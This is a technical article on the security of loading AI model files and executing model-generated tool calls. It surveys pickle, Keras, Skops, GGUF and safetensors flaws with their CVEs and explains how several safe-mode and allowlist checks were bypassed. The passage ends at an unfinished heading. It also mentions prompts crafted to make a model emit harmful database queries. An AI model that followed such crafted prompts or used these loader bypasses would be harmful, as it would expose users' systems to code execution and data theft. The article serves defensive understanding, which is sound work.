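# Checking and isolating AI model files and tool calls before they run

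## What is loaded, what is called, and what can go wrong

People who run a large language model load it from a set of files, called model artifacts. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stored as tensors (arrays of numbers with a type and a shape). Smaller files give the model's dimensions, vocabulary and conversation format, and sometimes include extra program code. These files are untrusted input because the person who opens them usually did not make them. Once the model is running, the text it writes is a second source of untrusted input. The surrounding software treats some of that text as tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments.

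Model files and tool calls both pass through a parser, the code that turns bytes or text into a structure the program can use. Attackers have long targeted parsers. Some file formats allow arbitrary code execution, which lets whoever wrote the file run instructions with the rights of the program that opens it. An error in the parser can corrupt memory. A well-formed tool call can still cause a program to delete the wrong directory.

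### Loading a model

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a public repository of models, and maintains Transformers, a Python library that loads them in one line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes most of what happens when that line runs.

The caller supplies a name, such as `google/gemma-7b`, and the library downloads the configuration and weights from the repository of that name. The repository's publisher supplies all of these files and can change them, so a later download under the same name may contain different files unless the caller specifies an exact version by its commit hash.

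The library then reads `config.json`. JSON is a plain-text format of nested lists and name-value pairs, and this file gives settings such as the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the numeric type of the weights. In the simplest case, the library builds a model of the stated size, fills it with random numbers, and then replaces them with the real weights. The values in this file therefore determine how much memory the library needs before it loads any weights.

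The configuration also determines which code runs, because the AutoModel class reads it to pick the Python class that implements the architecture. Normally that class ships with Transformers, so the publisher only chooses among classes that the library's maintainers wrote. A publisher with a new architecture can put the class in the repository instead. To load it, the caller has to set `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets the publisher's Python run on the caller's machine. The Hub scans every repository for malware, but Hugging Face still tells users to take extra care when loading custom code.

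Transformers loads the weights next. When a model exceeds 50 GB, the library's saving function splits it over several files and writes an index, a JSON table that maps each tensor's name to the file that holds it. The publisher supplies this table too. If the repository offers weights in safetensors, a format that contains a JSON header and raw tensor bytes but no code, Transformers loads those. Older PyTorch weights use pickle, Python's built-in format for serialization (writing an object to bytes) and deserialization (rebuilding it), and a pickle file is a small program that runs when it is loaded.

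The last artifact is the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. According to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, it is written in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like code, and comes with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes. A typical template loops over the messages and prints each one's role and content, with markers in between. Hugging Face notes that even two models fine-tuned from the same base can need different markers, so a single template in the library would not work for every model. Each time the program prepares a conversation for the model, it combines the publisher's template with messages written by the user and the application.

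### From generated text to a running function

According to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, "A model cannot actually call the tool itself." The model produces text, and other software determines what to do with it.

In that guide's worked example, a developer writes a Python function, `get_current_temperature`, that takes a location and a unit. The library describes the function in JSON Schema, a language for specifying valid JSON, using its name, argument types and documentation text but not the code inside it. The chat template copies this description into the prompt. When a user asks how warm it is in Paris, the model generates a JSON object inside a pair of tags, with the function's name and two arguments, "Paris, France" and "celsius". The user typed neither value. The model inferred the country from the city, and the unit from the country and an instruction in the system message. The argument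 values therefore come from the model, and any text in its prompt can influence them.

A parser then has to find the tool call in the model's raw output. vLLM, an open-source server for running models, has more than twenty parsers because some model families write calls as JSON, others inside XML-like tags, and others as a Python list. vLLM's *Tool Calling* describes an automatic mode in which the model writes freely and the parser extracts what it can, so arguments may be malformed or violate the schema. Two stricter modes use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would make a valid output impossible. These modes guarantee a call that can be parsed, "not a high-quality one".

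The application executes each tool call. In vLLM's short example, it looks up the function's name in a table, decodes the arguments and passes them to the function without checking them. That is fine for a weather lookup. The application then appends the result to the conversation as a string, which becomes part of the model's next input. If the tool fetched a web page, the page's author has supplied some of that input.

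### Four kinds of failure

Input on either path can do harm in four ways. The examples are publicly known flaws, each listed with its CVE number (its identifier in the common register of vulnerabilities). They come from two surveys, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) and *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* by Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026).

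- The format runs code by design. A Transformers function loaded checkpoints through pickle, so a malicious checkpoint could run its author's code (CVE-2024-3568).
- The parser has a bug that malformed input triggers. A reader for GGUF, the single-file format of llama.cpp and related programs, did not check whether it had obtained memory for a name, and went on to use a null pointer (CVE-2024-41130).
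- The input exhausts memory or time. Transformers had a flaw of this sort in ordinary supporting code (CVE-2025-5197).
- The input is valid and its content is harmful. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, ran database queries that a model had written, and a crafted prompt could make the model write a proper query that stole or altered data (CVE-2024-8309).

A fix for one of these failures may not prevent another. Removing code from a weight format prevents the first kind of failure for files in that format, but the GGUF flaw was in a parser for a format that stores weights as plain data. Fixing every parser would still not stop the LangChain query, because the query was valid.

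Some cases are hard to classify. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives applications one interface to many models, passed the chat template from a downloaded `tokenizer_config.json` to the Jinja engine without adequate validation, so a malicious file could execute code on the server (CVE-2024-2952). The file need not be malformed, because Jinja evaluates expressions by design. The flaw therefore belongs to the first kind, although most people would consider the file just a configuration file.

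### Recognizing input before acting on it

In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out a general theory of why parsers fail so often, which they developed for network protocols and named language-theoretic security. They treat the inputs a program should accept as a formal language, meaning a set of strings. The designer writes a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines exactly which strings are valid, and a parser built from the grammar checks the input before anything else acts on it. In most programs, however, programmers write the checks by hand at various points in the code, and the inputs that pass rarely match exactly what the rest of the program assumes. Crafted input can then control the program's unintended behaviour much as a program controls a processor. The article calls this accidental computer a "weird machine".

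How hard the check is depends on the language. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. "One or more digits" is regular: it contains `7` and `2026` but not `20x6`, and the machine only has to remember whether it has seen a digit yet and whether anything else has turned up. A context-free language allows nesting, and its machine needs a stack, a memory that grows with the depth of the nesting. The standard small example has the grammar

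S → ( S ) | nothing

which generates `()`, `(())`, `((()))` and so on, besides the empty string. No fixed memory is enough here. Suppose that a machine has k states. Feed it 0, 1, 2, up to k opening brackets: that makes k + 1 different counts, so two of them, say i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. From there it cannot tell them apart, and if it accepts i opening brackets followed by i closing ones, it also accepts j followed by i, which is wrong.

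The same argument applies to JSON. Because it nests lists inside lists, a filter made of regular expressions (patterns that describe regular languages) cannot validate it. Sassaman and colleagues still recommend JSON, because programs that exchange nested objects need a context-free language, but they advise against using anything more complex than that.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes what a designer loses with each gain in expressive power. For regular languages and deterministic context-free ones (roughly, those that a stack machine can read without guessing), an algorithm can decide whether two grammars define the same language. No general algorithm can do this for stronger classes, so there is no general way to prove that two parsers of such a format agree. If an input can express any computation, a recognizer may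 never halt on an invalid string. Pickle can call arbitrary Python functions, so predicting what a pickle file will do is in general as hard as predicting what a Python program will do.

Length fields are a more debatable case. According to the report, any format in which one value determines the structure of another part is at least context-sensitive, a class above context-free, and weight files contain many such values. But a fixed-width length field has finitely many possible values, so a machine with an enormous number of states could handle it, and the language might even be regular. The practical worry remains that the parser has to read a number chosen by a stranger and use it to find the rest of the file.

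Disagreement between parsers has done real damage. In the report's best example, an attacker could ask a certificate authority to sign a certificate for a name consisting of `www.paypal.com`, a zero byte, and a domain that the attacker owned. The authority's software read the whole name and signed because it ended in the attacker's domain. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name, so they accepted the certificate as PayPal's. Anyone who checks a model file with one program and loads it with another runs the same kind of risk.

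A grammar can also capture some of an application's intended use. An SQL injection attack sends a database a query that is valid SQL but that the application was never meant to send. Patterson's 2005 tool Dejector used a set of known-good queries to reduce the SQL grammar to the rules needed to produce queries with the same structure. Sassaman and colleagues claim that this approach gives complete security from SQL injection. That seems right for the structure of a query, but a query with a permitted structure that names the wrong customer still gets through. They claim less for the theory as a whole, conceding that a provably correct parser reduces what an attacker can reach but does not make a system unexploitable.

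Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents. *CBCL* (2026) describes the design of a language for messages between agents, and claims it is the first agent protocol built on these principles from the start. It also cites von Hippel and Miyazono's argument that AI security is fundamentally a problem of this kind, and that the main places to attack are the parsing of model output and the use of tools. The argument is persuasive for malformed input, but less so for the LangChain query, unless someone can write a grammar of the queries that should run.

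### How disclosed flaws divide

Wang and colleagues collected 529 vulnerabilities disclosed between late 2022 and 2024 in 77 open-source projects, and first posted their study in February 2025. The data is now old, but the breakdown by cause is still useful. The study uses its own categories, so the clearest cases are mapped below onto the four kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Causes that Wang and colleagues counted | Flaws |
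|---|---|---|
| Format runs code by design | Unsafe deserialization of model files (28), code in prompt templates (7) | 35 |
| Bug in the parser or loader | Memory corruption while parsing a model (6), file paths that escape the intended directory (3) | 9 |
| Memory or time exhausted | Uncontrolled resource consumption | 23 |
| Valid input, harmful content | Unchecked model output leading to code injection (11), SQL injection (5), file manipulation (4), scripts in web pages (3), forged server requests (1) | 24 |

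That makes 91 of the 529 flaws, about 17 percent. The mapping is rough, because another 32 flaws involve out-of-range values, division by zero and similar errors, and some of these may well be parser bugs. Most of the rest are ordinary web-application flaws such as weak access control. The sample is also skewed toward flaws that earn bounties, since 348 of the 529 came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software.

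In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and found no new class of coding weakness peculiar to language models. Code injection was the most common label, with 24 advisories, followed by unsafe deserialization and one of the command injection labels, with 22 each. Three labels for resource exhaustion appear 37 times in total, though one advisory can carry several labels. Resource exhaustion therefore ranks above deserialization here, whereas it ranked below in the older study (23 against 28). The two studies used such different sources that this change is not good evidence of a trend.

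Ma and colleagues examined 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 components and found 41 that an attacker needs the language model to exploit. Wang and colleagues count 98 flaws as specific to language models, but much of the difference comes from how the two groups define the category. Wang and colleagues include malicious model files, which Ma and colleagues exclude because such files do their damage while loading, before the model has produced any text, through a weakness that programmers knew about long before language models. Ma and colleagues' definition is more useful for deciding where to put a check, because it separates the load path from the tool-call path.

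Of the 41 flaws, 21 are rated critical. Only three were in the code that parses or dispatches the model's output, including one in a vLLM tool-call parser. Another 34 came from what the software then did with that output. It executed generated code in 20 cases, ran a generated query in seven, and let the model choose a tool or fill in the tool's arguments in seven.

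## Choosing a file format

The person who saves a model chooses its file format, which largely determines what an attacker can put in the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) draws two distinctions between formats. A code-based format stores program objects directly, as pickle does, while a data-based format describes the model in a declarative notation such as JSON. A self-contained format holds everything the library needs to rebuild the model with one call. Other formats hold only weights or only settings, so the user has to get the rest elsewhere.

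The two distinctions are independent. The deep learning framework PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only=True`, that reads pickle, a code-based format, but accepts little more than tensors and simple values from it. Keras, another framework, saves a whole model as JSON plus weights. XGBoost, a library for models built from many small decision trees, also saves whole models as JSON. Its JSON contains no code because all XGBoost models share a structure that the library already implements. A self-contained JSON file can therefore be fairly harmless, depending on what it can make the library do.

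### What the maintainers promise

A security policy is a good guide to how much safety a format's maintainers promise, because it states which flaws they count as bugs. The native format of TensorFlow, Google's deep learning framework, is SavedModel, a directory containing the weights and a graph of the operations to perform. According to TensorFlow's security policy, those operations are so powerful that users should assume an untrusted SavedModel executes arbitrary code. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned shared models into malware using only TensorFlow's own functions. The maintainers do not treat such attacks as vulnerabilities, because they have already told users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, which limits what running code can read, write and contact.

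PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as of version 2.6, also describes models as programs and tells users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with the restricted mode off. It describes that mode as secure "to our knowledge", but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors, which it ranks as the safest and most limited format. PyTorch also has TorchScript, which stores a model's code alongside its weights. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists TorchScript and HDF5, the older Keras format, among the formats that permit executable content during loading.

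Scikit-learn's *Model persistence* compares five ways to save a model from this library of traditional machine learning methods. It calls ONNX the "most secure option". An ONNX file describes the model as a graph built from a limited set of predefined operators, so it can run without Python. However, many scikit-learn models do not convert to ONNX, and the original Python object is lost. Even with ONNX, the maintainers advise using a sandbox, because the graph can represent arbitrary computations. Skops, a format that checks the types in a file before building them, is worth considering for users who need the Python object back but have doubts about its source. Pickle, joblib and cloudpickle all use the pickle protocol, and the maintainers reserve them for sources the user trusts completely.

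llama.cpp's *Security Policy* is harder to interpret. The maintainers accept vulnerability reports about the code that reads GGUF. They also exclude every topic in their advice on safe use, and the first of those topics is untrusted models, which they want users to run in a sandbox every time. Someone who found a GGUF file that corrupts memory could cite either passage.

Safetensors, the format that can express the least, comes with the strongest security claim. It prevents arbitrary code execution, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), and Kellas and colleagues report that it has undergone independent security audits.

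| Format | What a file can express | Whole model or weights only | What the maintainers promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | Calls to almost any Python function | Either | Nothing for untrusted files: loading can run arbitrary code (scikit-learn) |
| TorchScript | A PyTorch model's code and weights | Whole model | Running an untrusted model equals running untrusted code (PyTorch) |
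| SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, some with access to files and the network | Whole model | Users should assume arbitrary code execution (TensorFlow) |
| HDF5 (`.h5`) in Keras | Layers and settings, with Python bytecode in some layers | Either | A legacy format, which Keras's safe mode covers only since version 3.11.3 |
| `.keras` | Layers and settings in JSON, names of classes and functions, bytecode in some layers | Whole model | Safe mode refuses the bytecode by default |
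| Skops | A JSON tree of Python types and functions | Whole model | The loader builds only types on a default list or one the user supplies |
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operators | Whole model, for prediction | No security claim of its own; scikit-learn's maintainers rank it safest and advise a sandbox |
| GGUF | Metadata, a chat template and tensors | Weights and settings; llama.cpp supplies the architecture code | Untrusted models always belong in a sandbox (llama.cpp) |
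| safetensors | Tensor names, types, shapes and values | Weights only | No arbitrary code execution (Linux Foundation) |

### How a JSON file came to call functions

Digregorio and colleagues tested the `.keras` and Skops formats because both store a whole model and their developers present them as the secure choice. They read the source code and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each project, that all let a model file run an attacker's code.

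A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive, and its central part is a `config.json` that lists the model's layers. For each layer, the JSON gives a Python class and the module that contains it. Keras imports the module, finds the class and creates the layer with the arguments in the file. The JSON described so far contains no code, but the names in it determine what Keras calls.

A Keras Lambda layer wraps any Python expression, which Keras compiles and stores in the model file as bytecode. Versions before 2.13 ran this bytecode without any check. Version 2.13 added `safe_mode`, a setting that is on by default and rejects stored bytecode. *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (CERT/CC, 2024) made the problem public in April 2024 as CVE-2024-3660. Google held that it was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already covered it. CERT/CC, a centre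 that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, issued the identifier anyway to give users a reason to upgrade.

Digregorio and colleagues showed that an attacker did not need the bytecode. If the JSON named an ordinary Python function, Keras accepted it as a layer without further checks, so a file could name a standard function that starts other programs (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 fixed this by limiting a file's imports to an allowlist of modules.

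The allowlist was coarse. It checked only the first part of the module's name and passed anything from Keras itself or three sister packages, according to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025). Keras has many helper functions that were not written with hostile callers in mind. Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog found that a model could call one of them to download a file to a location the attacker chose, overwriting what was there (CVE-2025-8747). Digregorio and colleagues independently found the same route, and their model used it to call an internal function that switched off safe mode and then to have Keras load a second model without protection (CVE-2025-9906). In the second fix, Keras's developers required every imported object to belong to the class of things that Keras can save, and put several of the abused helpers on a denylist.

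The third Keras flaw was easy to exploit. When a user loaded an HDF5 file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras dropped the setting before calling the older loading routine, printed no warning and ran any code in the Lambda layers (CVE-2025-9905). TensorFlow's *load model* documentation describes the setting as applying only to the newer format, and CERT/CC had pointed out the gap in 2024, but few users seem to have understood this. In an informal test described in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the person who found the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting.

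Google's security team marked this last report as infeasible to fix and told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary. In an earlier exchange, the team had written, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3.

Later flaws support Google's view, at least for Keras. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a flaw in version 3.13.0 that let a `.keras` file make Keras load a separate SavedModel even with safe mode on, allowing everything that format can do. In version 3.14.0, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481*, some functions treated an unset safe mode as if it had been explicitly switched off. Each repair blocked one route from a name in the JSON to a dangerous call, but the next flaw used a different route.

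The repairs also reach users slowly. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the next two were releases from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Digregorio and colleagues rightly offer this only as a hint, since automated builds that request a fixed version could account for many of the downloads.

### When the check and the loader read different fields

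Skops has a stricter design than Keras. Its loader rejects every type that is not on a list of trusted types, and `get_untrusted_types()` shows any other types in the file for the user to approve. However, the check and the loader did not always read the same part of the file, which weakened this protection.

Two flaws in Skops arose because its check and its loader read the same file differently, as happened with the PayPal certificate. A Skops file can refer to an attribute or method of an object the loader has already built. The check examined the declared class and module, but the loader ignored both and used a third field, the attribute's name, which the check never read. A file could therefore declare a harmless integer type and reach Python's internal functions from a trusted object (CVE-2025-54413). A file can also refer to a function from Python's `operator` module. The check joined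 the declared module and function name into one string, but the loader discarded the module, so a name that looked like part of scikit-learn could lead to a function that calls other functions (CVE-2025-54412).

Skops 0.12.0 fixed both flaws. The declared type now has to match the actual object, the user sees every attribute that a file reads, and the module has to be `operator`.

The remaining flaw was in a convenience function that loads a model to write its documentation page. If the file was not a valid ZIP archive, the function silently loaded it with joblib, which uses pickle, even if the file's name ended in `.skops` (CVE-2025-54886). Since version 0.13.0, the user has to allow this explicitly. As with HDF5 in Keras, an old format kept for compatibility made it possible to bypass the checks on the new one.

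The current skops documentation describes the loader as ready for production use, whereas an earlier version warned of possible security issues. It also advises users to load files only from sources they trust, which is sensible but removes much of the reason for choosing the format over pickle.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's security depends on how much it can express, not on its notation, and their evidence supports this well. Keras and Skops both use JSON to rebuild many kinds of Python objects, so their developers have to anticipate every harmful combination. XGBoost also uses JSON, but not to rebuild such a wide range of objects. Google's statement that models are code is right about formats that can name functions but too broad for formats that hold only numbers.

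### What the word "safe" does to users

The same researchers surveyed 62 people through social media and direct contact to find out how labels affect people, and analysed responses from the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. They did not tell respondents that the survey was about security. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short scripts.

Two Keras scripts differed only in the safe mode setting. Respondents' mean comfort was 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8. With safe mode on, four of the nine respondents who worked mainly in cybersecurity raised this concern, as did four of the other 44.

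Some increase in comfort is reasonable, because safe mode does block stored bytecode. For PyTorch, comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0 when the script loaded weights only, a smaller gain than for safe mode, although loading weights only is arguably the stronger protection. Keras and PyTorch both allow arbitrary code by design when the protection is off, yet 44 people worried about the Keras script and only 28 about the PyTorch one, probably because `safe_mode=False` sounds more like a warning than `weights_only=False`, which sounds like a convenience. The survey data aren't enough to confirm this, because the researchers also told respondents that the weights-only script needed a model definition from elsewhere, possibly from shared code.

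The differences between paired scripts were statistically significant, but the sample was small and the researchers recruited it informally. They call the results indicative, and the exact means can't be assumed to hold for practitioners in general.

### What people use

Kellas and colleagues measured which formats people publish on the Hugging Face Hub, looking at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They identified formats by file extension and repeated the count ten times over about two years. In that time the set grew from 2,296 repositories to 16,661. In March 2025, about 44.9 percent of these repositories contained a pickle file, and 21 percent offered the model only as pickle. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

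Repositories containing pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also held safetensors files, which the Transformers library loads in preference to pickle. The 400 million monthly downloads from pickle-only repositories are a better measure of exposure, although some of those users will have had PyTorch's restricted mode on.

People kept using pickle even though Safetensors had been available since September 2022 and GGUF since August 2023. Kellas and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with PyTorch and difficulty converting models, and they note that publishers who do convert a model often keep the old file as well. Conversion can also be a security risk. Skops has a command that converts a pickle into a Skops file, but it has to load the pickle first, so the Skops developers restrict the command to files that the user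 trusts absolutely. The safe time to convert a model is before publication, when the person converting the file is the one who made it.

These numbers are now a year and a half old, and more recent claims are less precise. On 8 April 2026, the PyTorch Foundation, a vendor-neutral body within the Linux Foundation, added safetensors to its hosted projects, which include PyTorch and vLLM. Hugging Face had developed and maintained the format until then. In its press release, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) calls safetensors one of the most widely adopted formats of its kind but gives no figure.

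The move puts safetensors in the same foundation as PyTorch, the framework that did most to spread pickle. Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face describe the aim as "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". The release does not commit PyTorch to that default, so for now only the governance of safetensors has changed. The release also claims that the format's arrival in the foundation minimizes the security risks of model architectures, which safetensors cannot do because its files don't contain the architecture.

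### Who supplies the architecture

Model weights are useless without code that defines how to combine them. Weights-only formats leave this code out, so users must get it elsewhere, which is why Digregorio and colleagues object that these formats "merely shift the trust problem." Code from an unverified source can do everything that a malicious pickle could.

The security benefit of safetensors depends on where the model's code comes from. For most popular language models, the code is part of Transformers or llama.cpp, which the user has already installed and has to trust anyway, so shifting trust from the weights file to that code improves security. With `trust_remote_code=True`, this benefit disappears because an attacker who controls the repository can keep the safetensors file harmless and put malicious instructions in the Python file next to it.

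PyTorch's maintainers recommend distributing weights and code separately, and checking the origin or checksum of the code. This helps only if the weights and code come from different sources. Someone who downloads both from the same stranger gains little beyond a file that is easier to inspect.

A restricted format is less of a problem for language models than for much of machine learning. Digregorio and colleagues observe that most people only run these models, because training them is too expensive, and so have little need to save a modified architecture. But a scikit-learn user with a custom processing step may be unable to store it in ONNX or Skops. The obvious alternative is then cloudpickle, which has all of pickle's risks.

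A weights-only file can be unsafe even when the code that loads it is trusted. TensorFlow checkpoints are weights-only, but they can contain text as well as numbers, and the maintainers warn about programs that use a loaded value to build a file path. A malicious checkpoint that contains no code could still make a user's own program read or write the wrong file.

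## Checking a weight file byte by byte

A weights-only format keeps the attacker's code out of the file, but the loader still has to use numbers the attacker chose. These numbers give the length of the header, the shape of each tensor and where its bytes begin. A loader that uses a false number without checking it may read or write memory outside the space it reserved. The safetensors loader and llama.cpp, which loads GGUF files, have both contained the same arithmetic mistake, which could stop the program in safetensors and let a file overwrite memory in llama.cpp.

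### The safetensors rules

A safetensors file has three parts, according to Hugging Face's specification, *Crate safetensors*. The first 8 bytes hold a number N, with the least significant byte first. The next N bytes are the header, a JSON object that maps each tensor's name to its element type, shape and a pair of offsets marking where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the file is the data buffer. Offsets count from the start of this buffer, not from the start of the file. The header may also contain a `__metadata__` entry for notes, whose values must be text strings.

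Hugging Face wrote the reference loader in the programming language Rust. The source code, Docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, makes these checks before the program can use any tensor:

1. The file has at least 8 bytes, and N is at most 100,000,000.
2. The header ends within the file.
3. The header is valid UTF-8 text and valid JSON. Each tensor entry has one of 20 known types, a shape made of non-negative whole numbers, and two offsets.
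4. With the tensors sorted by offset, the first begins at 0 and each later one begins exactly where the previous one ended. No tensor ends before it begins.
5. The product of a tensor's dimensions and its bits per element fits in a machine integer.
6. That product is a whole number of bytes and equals the distance between the tensor's two offsets.
7. The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file.

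Together, these rules assign every byte of the buffer to exactly one tensor. If tensors could overlap, a small file could fill a large amount of memory. One of the library's tests builds a header with ten tensors that all use the same 16 bytes and confirms that the loader rejects it.

The checks need only the header and the file's length, so the time they take does not grow with the size of the weights. A program can also load only the tensors it needs. Hugging Face reports that loading the language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds with safetensors, compared with ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch weights.

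The limit on N stops an attacker from making the loader parse an enormous JSON text. Hugging Face claims that this limit and the ban on overlaps make denial of service "almost impossible", which seems a little strong. The format allows empty tensors, which take up no space in the buffer. Each needs a JSON entry of about 55 characters, so roughly 1.8 million fit under the limit, and each becomes a separate object in memory. The damage is bounded, but it would noticeably affect a server that opens many uploaded files at once.

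The loader also accepts headers with leading spaces, although the specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace. The loader's developers wrote a check for the brace but left it commented out, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. The same source file already contains a change marked 0.6.0. Accepting the spaces is harmless in itself, but a stricter loader would reject some files that the reference loader accepts.

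### A file with two tensors

Consider a file with two tensors. Tensor `a` has type F32 (32-bit floating point) and shape 2 by 3, and occupies bytes 0 to 24 of the buffer. Tensor `b` has type F16 (16-bit floating point) and shape 4, and occupies bytes 24 to 32. The end offset is the position just after a tensor's last byte, so both tensors can use the number 24. The header is:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
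```

This text has 112 characters, so N is 112 and the whole file has 8 + 112 + 32 = 152 bytes. N is far below the limit, and the header ends at byte 120, inside the file. The loader then checks each tensor.

| Tensor | Begins at | Size from shape and type | Size from offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0, the start of the buffer | 2 × 3 × 32 bits = 192 bits = 24 bytes | 24 − 0 = 24 bytes |
| `b` | 24, where `a` ended | 4 × 16 bits = 64 bits = 8 bytes | 32 − 24 = 8 bytes |

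The last offset is 32, and 32 + 8 + 112 = 152, the length of the file. The loader accepts it.

Suppose an attacker changes the shape of `a` to 2 by 4. Eight 32-bit elements need 32 bytes, but the offsets still span only 24, so the loader rejects the file. Changing the end offset of `a` to 32 doesn't help, because `b` still begins at 24. If the attacker also moves `b` to bytes 32 to 40, it ends 8 bytes past the end of the file, and the final check fails. The attacker can pass every check only by adding 8 bytes to the file, which makes the header match the data.

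A file with appended data fails the check for the same reason. With 10 extra bytes, the file is 162 bytes long, but the header still accounts for only 152. A file missing its last two bytes also fails.

Some false headers still pass. If the attacker changes the shape of `a` from 2 by 3 to 3 by 2, the tensor still has six elements and 24 bytes. Only code that knows the model's architecture can tell that the shape is wrong. The loader also doesn't check the values, so a tensor may contain infinities, NaN (not a number) values, or hidden data.

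### What the 2023 audit changed

Some of these checks were added after the format was created. Hugging Face, the AI research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library in March 2023, before they made it a default. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings from two person-weeks of work, with three rated medium severity and none rated high.

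The safetensors loader that the auditors reviewed checked that each tensor followed the previous one, but never compared the last offset with the length of the file, so a valid file still passed after someone appended data to it. The auditors used this to build polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once, by combining safetensors with ZIP, PDF, TensorFlow's TFRecords and the native Keras format. The PDF of their report is also a polyglot, and unzipping it yields the four examples. A scanner might therefore find ordinary safetensors weights in a file that a different loader opens as a Keras model.

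An attacker may be able to make a safetensors file pass for another format without appending anything. Many programs recognize a format by the first few bytes of a file, and in safetensors those bytes are the header length, N. Dahlgren and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature. The limit on N rules out many signatures. For example, GGUF files begin with the letters "GGUF", which the safetensors loader would read as a length of at least 1.18 billion bytes, well over the limit. The auditors recommended giving safetensors its own signature and version number, but the format still has neither.

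The auditors also worried about JSON, because its standard does not specify what a parser should do when a name appears twice. Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, while a popular Go parser keeps the first, so a file with a repeated tensor name could load as different tensors in different programs. According to the auditors, the JSON library behind the reference loader rejects such files, but an independent Python reader accepted them without a warning.

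Hugging Face responded by banning duplicate names in the specification, with the caveat "Not all parsers may respect this." Loaders that enforce the ban on gaps have some further protection. If a parser drops one of two entries with the same name, the dropped entry's bytes usually belong to no tensor, so the loader rejects the file. The ban on gaps doesn't help when both entries point to the same bytes but give different shapes.

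The auditors advised replacing the JSON header with a binary one in the long term. Hugging Face has kept JSON. It calls the choice "pretty arbitrary" but notes that the header is readable and that parsing it takes far less time than loading the tensors.

When Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes in April 2023, it counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had addressed the duplicate names and the unchecked values by improving the documentation. It had also banned empty tensors, but lifted the ban because PyTorch produces them. The only route to arbitrary code execution was in a separate script that converts PyTorch files, which requires opening a pickle. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt to that script.

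EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* claims more than the evidence supports. Before the fixes, the auditors rated the library's arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak, and they warned against treating their findings as complete. Still, two people searched for a week without finding a way to run code through the loader, and Hugging Face then fixed most of the defects they did find, which is good evidence for a small program. Hugging Face compares about 400 lines of code for safetensors with 210,000 for the HDF5 library. The main safetensors source file now has nearly 900 lines before its tests, but it is still far smaller than HDF5.

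### How GGUF differs

A GGUF file holds the model's weights, the tokenizer's vocabulary and other settings. The Mintlify documentation for ggml, the library that llama.cpp is built on, gives the order of these parts in the file.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header (24 bytes) | The letters "GGUF", the version (now 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata entries | For each: a name, the type of the value, and the value |
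| Tensor entries | For each: a name, the number of dimensions, the dimensions, the element type and an offset |
| Padding | Filler up to the next multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes by default |
| Tensor data | The values themselves |

Every string and array in the file is stored with its length. A parser needs the lengths in the first metadata entry to find the second, and it has to work through every entry to reach the tensors. A vocabulary can add tens of thousands of strings, each with a length that the publisher chose. One metadata entry can also change the alignment, and with it where the tensor data begins. The safetensors loader reads a single length and leaves the rest of the header to a widely used JSON library, but llama.cpp's developers have to write their own C++ code to handle each of these numbers.

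The parser requires the alignment to be a power of two, allows a tensor at most four dimensions, and caps a string at 1 GiB and an array at about a billion elements, according to code quoted in Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026). It also tracks how many bytes remain in the file. But most of the serious flaws have come from calculations that combine several numbers, each of which can look acceptable by itself.

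### How a size can wrap around to zero

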